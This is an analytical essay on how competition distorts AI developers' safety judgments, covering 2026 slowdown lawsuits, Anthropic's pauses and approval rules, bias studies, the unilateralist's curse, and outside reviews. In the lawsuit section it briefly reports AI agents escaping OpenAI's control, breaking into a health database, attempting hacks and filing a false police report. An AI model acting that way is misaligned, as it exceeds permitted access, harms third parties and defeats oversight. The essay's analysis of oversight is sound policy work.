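Within days of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. They claim the agreement could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Scripps News, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

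The suit exposes a conflict between competition law and what makes a conditional promise work. A promise influences rivals more if it is public, names them and states exactly what they must do in return. The same features make it look more like an offer, and a rival's matching statement more like an acceptance. Companies that want to avoid this risk will keep their promises vague. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid the problem, since companies would not need to agree with one another.

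The administration criticized the idea. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown.

### The position in December 2026

Most of the progress was on the first step. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar measures across the industry. Several leading companies signed a commitment to police their own models as part of an agreement with Trump. Amodei also called for joint limits on pace in September, but none followed, and at the end of November he was still asking Congress to create them.

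His second essay, published on 30 November, proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. Tech Trenches reports that the speed limit would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Unlike the companies' conditional promises, such a law would bind companies that refused to join and could not be rewritten by any company.

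Amodei also announced restraint that did not depend on rivals. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to make later models more capable, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Tech Trenches. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Anthropic may extend it if security has not improved enough by January (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026)). A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Their statement came too soon to be good evidence that Anthropic's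 delay had influenced anyone.

These measures show that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage without waiting for others, which its February policy neither required nor ruled out. But they are decisions about particular models, so rivals can learn little from them about what the company will do next time. Amodei still says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on what the company believes, which rivals cannot check.

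Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about the six-week delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, when a false statement would have carried legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The embedded evaluators could make the next delay easier to trust by recording the planned start date for training beforehand and publishing the actual one afterwards.

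## When the decider is one of the competitors

When Anthropic decides whether to resume training, it will compare two futures in which it is a competitor, as OpenAI did before restarting its largest run in August. That comparison would be hard even for an impartial analyst, and a competitor also has reasons to err in a particular direction.

### A stake in the answer

People who gain from a conclusion tend to find the evidence for it stronger, even when they are trying to be accurate. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave 94 pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a car driver. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded, earning a bonus if the guess was close, and then the pair tried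 to negotiate a settlement. Both lost money if they failed to settle.

Half the pairs learned their roles before they read the file. In those pairs, the motorcyclist's guess was on average about $18,600 higher than the driver's, and 28 percent of the negotiations failed. In the other half, who read the same file first, the average gap was about $6,900, and 6 percent of the negotiations failed. Knowing which side they were on seems to have changed how people read the evidence.

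Warning people about the bias did little good, because they expected to find it in their opponents and not in themselves. Asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating worked much better. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, this exercise reduced the gap from about $21,800 to $4,700 and the failure rate from 35 to 4 percent.

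A developer's staff are like the students who learned their roles first. When they read safety test results, they already know which conclusion would keep the launch on schedule. Companies employ people whose job is to object, which the students did not have, but they also have billions of dollars at stake, far more than the students did.

Professional researchers show a similar pattern. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, yet they were no worse on the usual measures of quality. Part of the difference may arise because manufacturers mostly test products that are likely to succeed. But a sponsor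 can also choose a flattering comparison, such as a rival drug at too low a dose, and a reader who checks only the methods would miss it. An AI developer has the same freedom when it chooses a baseline.

### A clearer view of its own safeguards

A company could also misjudge its rival without wanting to. Suppose A and B have built identical models, each with a 45 percent chance of causing a disaster if it had no safeguards. Each company has two safeguards, and each safeguard cuts the remaining risk by two-thirds, first to 15 percent and then to 5 percent. A knows about only one of B's safeguards because B keeps the other secret, so A estimates its own risk at 5 percent and B's at 15 percent. B likewise knows about only one of A's safeguards, so it estimates its own risk at 5 percent and A's at 15 percent.

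A should also know more about its own failures, which would push its estimate the other way, but companies often discover those failures late. Of the three break-ins that Anthropic found when it searched its records in July, the earliest had gone undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar. According to Mowshowitz, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the test concerned. The missing filters on contractors' conversations affected roughly 50,000 people. A company that counts the safeguards it has installed without knowing which are running will overestimate its own safety more than its rival's.

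### Both in safer hands

A thinks the danger is 5 percent if A gets there first and 15 percent if B does, and B thinks the opposite, so each concludes that it must lead. At most one of them can be right, and in the example above neither is.

Drivers make the same mistake. Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, asked students to compare themselves with the others in their group. Among the Americans, 88 percent thought they drove more safely than the median driver, as did 77 percent of the Swedes. Some may have defined safe driving differently, so a slow driver and an alert one could each think they were the safer of the two. Developers can differ in this way too, if one judges safety by its filters against biological weapons and another by how closely it monitors its agents.

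A can correct for this by treating B's confidence as evidence. If A has no better reason to trust its own ranking than B has to trust B's, it should expect both companies to be equally dangerous, so it doesn't matter who leads. If A can honestly give its ranking a 70 percent chance of being right and a 30 percent chance of being backwards, the expected difference between the companies is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4 percentage points instead of 10.

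Now suppose that A's risk of causing the disaster really is 5 percent and B's is 15, and that only the developer that arrives first can cause it. If each is equally likely to arrive first, the total risk is 10 percent. At best, racing would guarantee that A arrived first. That would lower the total risk to 5 percent if A stayed as careful as before, but haste that raised A's own risk to 10 percent would cancel the benefit. A smaller improvement in A's chances justifies less added risk. If racing raised A's chance of arriving first from 50 to 70 percent, it would lower the total risk by 0.2 × 10, or 2 percentage points, and any haste that made the winner more than 2 points more dangerous would do more harm than good.

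B will probably race as well, since it holds the same belief about itself. If both speed up equally, each still arrives first half the time. If haste doubles both dangers, to 10 and 30 percent, the total risk rises from 10 to 20 percent. The real difference in safety may also disappear. If A is safer because it tests for longer, it may have to give up the extra testing to keep pace with B.

### Forecasts that help to come true

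A company that expects a race buys computing power, hires researchers and shortens its tests, and its rival notices. Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social Interaction Basis of Cooperators' and Competitors' Beliefs About Others*, had people choose a cooperative or a competitive aim and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperative players who met a competitive partner soon began to compete in self-defence, and their partners often concluded that these players had been competitive all along. Someone who always competes will therefore see mostly competitive behaviour, which will seem to confirm their belief that other people are competitive.

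Even an outsider's predictions about AI can work like this. In August 2026, Axios quoted a commentator who thought that if every leading company except Anthropic slowed down, Anthropic would most likely be the first to reach AGI. A rival that believed this had a reason not to slow down.

Checking whether forecasts come true doesn't reveal the mistake. Suppose B releases within six months 90 percent of the time if A releases, but only 50 percent of the time if A withholds. If A always releases, it will see B follow nine times out of ten, and may conclude that B would almost certainly have released even if A had withheld. A's forecasts will look accurate, but A will have overestimated the chance that B releases if A withholds, which A needs to know to decide whether to withhold.

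### Mistakes that never come to light

Most people who make many similar decisions eventually learn from bad ones, but not if they never see what the rejected option would have led to. In 1979, a University of Texas medical school in Houston had already chosen 150 new students, partly by interview, when the state told it to take 50 more. The school had ranked the applicants who were still available near the bottom. DeVaul, Jervey and colleagues (1987) found in *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students* that the extra 50 did as well as the original 150, both at the school and in their first year of training afterwards.

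Until then, the interviewers would have seen the students they picked do well and had every reason to think they were good judges. They learned otherwise only because an outside authority overruled them. AI developers rarely get that kind of correction. If a company took a 10 percent risk of disaster with each of five releases, it would still have a 59 percent chance of having no disasters, and its confidence would probably grow after each safe release.

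### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that would remain even if no developer were selfish. Suppose the actual value to the world of releasing a certain kind of model is −1, so nobody should release it. Each developer estimates this value with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. Each developer therefore has a 16 percent chance of releasing the model, which is the chance that it overestimates the value by more than 1.

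If five developers estimate independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42 percent, so at least one releases 58 percent of the time. With ten developers, that figure is 82 percent. The chance of release rises even though no developer has become more reckless, because the one with the most optimistic estimate now decides for everyone.

GPT-2 is a mild example, since several groups could have published a full-size copy and only one had to. A more serious example is from 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues abroad to keep quiet about whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, because he feared that Germany would use the knowledge. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results anyway that April, and within days German physicists were writing to their government about the possibility of nuclear explosives. Someone else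 might have published soon afterwards, so the harm may have been small, but Szilard's caution achieved little once one group disagreed.

The mirror image arises when any one actor can block something. If a release is truly worth +1, each of five developers will wrongly think it harmful 16 percent of the time. If each has a veto, the group will block a good release 58 percent of the time. An assurance contract that every company must sign has this weakness. The table compares several rules for five developers with independent errors:

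| Rule | A release worth −1 goes ahead | A release worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 58% | almost 100% |
| Any one can block | almost 0% | 42% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any one can release, but only if its estimate is above 0.83 | 16% | 99% |

### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues consider three solutions. The developers can share what they know before anyone acts. Each can demand a better result before going ahead, as in the last row, to allow for the fact that the most optimistic actor decides. Or they can defer to the group, for instance by following the majority.

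A developer can also learn from its competitors' restraint. Suppose developer A thinks a release is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and its own tests give an estimate of 0.5. It should then be 73 percent confident that releasing is right. If it learns that four others ran equally good tests and all got estimates below zero, its confidence should fall to less than 1 percent. This inference holds only if the others held back because of their estimates. If they had no finished model, or no customers for one, their restraint is almost no evidence about the danger.

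The remedies also depend on developers making independent errors, but developers use similar tests and may all miss the same danger. If half the variance in their errors is shared, the chance that at least one of five developers goes ahead with a harmful release drops from 58 to 41 percent, because their estimates disagree less. But if they act on the average of their estimates, the chance of a harmful release rises from 1 to 10 percent.

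Self-interest makes this worse. Suppose every developer overestimates the value of releasing by 0.5 because it stands to profit. A lone developer then releases 31 percent of the time, and at least one of five does so 84 percent of the time. A majority vote lets the harmful release through 17 percent of the time, up from 3 percent, because voting cancels out random mistakes but not a bias that all five developers share.

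Each remedy also has practical problems. Sharing detailed test results could help thieves or rivals, and companies worry about antitrust law. A higher bar works only if everyone adopts it. If four developers demand an estimate above 0.83 and the fifth still releases at anything above zero, the chance of a harmful release rises from 16 to 27 percent. Deferring to the majority can be a mistake, because a lone dissenter is sometimes right. This is less of a worry for a developer that wants to withhold, since it can do so without stopping anyone else from releasing.

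### Approval by people without shares

Anthropic requires extra approval for decisions that rest on a comparison with competitors. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the safety policy, approve the company's risk reports and the plans that depend on them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve a report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The trust is meant to be a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. According to Anthropic, the trustees have no equity in the company or share in its profits, and they are independent of its managers and investors.

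The trustees have much less to gain from a release than the managers do, which solves part of the problem Babcock and colleagues found. The board is less independent, since Amodei sits on it. Both groups start from a report written by the company's own staff. If the report understates a rival's safeguards, the trustees have no obvious way to notice. It helps that the trustees also receive the internal criticism of the report, and that at least 200 employees see an unredacted version.

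A bigger weakness is that the procedure, like the duty to publish a comparison with competitors, applies only if the company has first judged the industry's total risk to be high. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, defines absolute risk as the risk the industry would impose if all developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. That can be well below the real total. If A poses a 5 percent risk and B a 15 percent risk, and the two are independent, the real total is 19 percent, while two developers like A would pose a total risk of just under 10 percent.

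In February, Anthropic judged the risk to be low or very low in all four categories it assessed. It concluded that its development passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do useful work, and added that it might have to rely more on this argument if the risks rose. It reached the same conclusion about costs and benefits in August. As long as the company rates the risk as low, it doesn't need to argue that its own share is small or get the extra approvals.

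Williams and Freund saw a similar danger in the old policy's exception for competitors, which gave Anthropic a reason to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. Under the present rules, it is easier for the company to find that the total risk is low. The company also writes the definitions. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may already provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold. It said the change describes the threat better, which may be true. But a company that changes a threshold as its models approach it will have trouble convincing others that competition played no part.

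Mowshowitz argues that the whole arrangement rests on trust because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, though he counts the veto points among the commitments that matter most. Williams and Freund suggested a firmer version, in which deploying any model above a stated capability would require board approval, even if the company found the risk to be low.

Requiring more approvals is not always better. Suppose four bodies must each agree to a release, and each wrongly rejects a good one 16 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would block about half of all good releases. In practice the four would read the same report and tend to make the same mistakes, so they would block fewer good releases but also catch fewer bad ones.

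### Outside reviewers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed one section of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) thought the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing response as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

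A reader who saw only the verdict would have learned that the company was right, but not that its reasons were inadequate, as METR showed. The same reasoning could give the wrong answer for the next model. The reviewers also had more information than the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes some of the material it had from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

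Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a model meets its demanding definition of "highly capable" and the public report leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. Since April the trust has also been able to request a review, but it had not requested one for the August report. Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one next time.

Who chooses and pays the reviewers can matter a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories. Some kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers picked the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the usual system reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded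 the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

Anthropic's rules give its reviewers some independence. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in the company, and its staff must not have close personal relationships there. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers, who may publish criticism. But the company still selects them. If all developers paid into a shared fund and reviewers were assigned by lot, reviewers would have less reason to worry about their next contract. There may not yet be enough qualified reviewers for this. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations exist for this work.

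Outsiders can also test the claim to be in safer hands, by judging several companies against one standard. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June:

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
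| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The grades give some support to Anthropic's view of itself. Anthropic came first overall and in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI led. But coming first can mean little, since no company got more than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for preventing the worst outcomes. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was 0.38 points, and nobody knows how to convert that into a difference in the chance of a disaster. Transparent companies may also score better than equally careful secretive ones, because the panel could grade only what it saw, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally,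 some of them citing competitors.

Publishing an analysis of competitors can help because the competitors can respond to it. If A reports that B has one safeguard when it has two, B can reveal the second, and both companies lose a reason to race. But B might exaggerate or prefer to keep its defences secret. Readers could use GovAI's three conditions for when weaker safeguards add no risk as a checklist for judging A's argument. At present, Anthropic has to publish such an analysis only in circumstances it has defined itself.

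### Predictions on record

A company that writes down its forecasts about rivals makes its errors easier to find. Suppose A has justified ten decisions by saying each time that B was 90 percent likely to release a similar model within six months, and B did so only five times. If A's estimates had been right and the ten cases independent, the chance of B releasing five times or fewer would have been about one in 600. The trustees could reasonably give the eleventh such forecast much less weight.

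Forecasts of what would follow release and withholding would be most useful if people with no stake in the launch made them. Those people could also list the weaknesses in the case for release, as Babcock's participants did for their own side's case. The evaluators that Amodei has proposed placing inside companies could keep the record.

A record also prevents arguments about what a company said. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post defending Anthropic's new policy, a reader recalled that almost every employee he had spoken to had described the old policy as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. Karnofsky remembered the old policy's purpose differently. Both may be honest, because self-interest can distort people's memories as much as their forecasts.

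### Regulators and courts

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to take the decision away from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want the judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

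The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with other people's use of their property, such as computer systems. They cite the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which they say the company did not discover until days later. They also cite later reports of agents that got into an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They say the danger has harmed them by forcing them to divert resources from other work. They reject the argument that someone else will develop unsafe AI anyway, writing that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

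A court that restrains only one AI company may give a competitor the lead. The plaintiffs avoid this problem by suing five companies together. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had paused training of its most capable models and wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". If an order covers competing companies together, none of them can use the risk of losing the lead to another as an excuse, although developers in other countries would remain unrestrained.

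A common objection to letting outsiders decide is that they know too little, but they could learn more if they had the legal power to demand information. Companies hold the test results, and a regulator that relies on their summaries will repeat their mistakes. Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not answered some of its questions. A court can order companies to hand over documents, such as old launch plans, and make executives testify under oath. Each side can also call experts to challenge the other's. A regulator with the right to inspect could get much of this information without a lawsuit.

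However, a court case can take years, while A's lead is six months, so the result could depend on whether a judge is willing to issue a temporary order on incomplete evidence. The nonprofits also have to show that the companies' conduct is unlawful, which is a different question from the one A faces. A court could reject their legal theory even if a pause would make everyone safer, or grant an order even if a pause would do more harm than good.

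### Governments and leaders with interests of their own

Governments compete too. According to Hindustan Times, the Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of weakening the United States against China. A government that compares its own companies with foreign ones can make all of A's mistakes. It gains from leading, it knows its own laboratories better than its rival's, and it will probably never find out what the other country would have done. A government's claim that AI is safer in its hands may be even harder to test than a company's, because no outside panel can inspect both countries.

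Governments don't always favour speed, though. According to the Future of Life Institute, the export-control order that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 came within days of the model's release and cited national security. The government may have been as concerned with keeping the model from rivals as with accidents. Judges have less of a stake in the race than ministers, but their orders apply only within their own country. An agreement between states would need inspectors whom both sides trusted.

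The companies that are ahead can also be biased in favour of restraint. If everyone stops, the leader keeps its lead and goes on selling what it has. It may sincerely believe in a pause that also benefits it, just as a company that is behind may sincerely doubt the danger. Consumers are pursuing this suspicion in federal court, where they accuse leading AI companies of colluding to slow down. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge refused in November to let SpaceX's AI division separate itself from the case.

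One way to judge a company's support for a rule is to ask whom the rule would burden most. Limits that apply only to the most capable models fall mainly on the leader, so a leader that supports them is giving something up. An expensive licence for every developer falls mainly on newcomers, so a leader's support for it is much weaker evidence that it is needed. The order that the nonprofits want would bind only the five defendants, so it could hardly shield them from smaller competitors. Instead, a developer outside the case could catch up during the freeze. Before granting the order, a judge would want to know how careful that developer was, and its competitors would probably be the best-informed witnesses.
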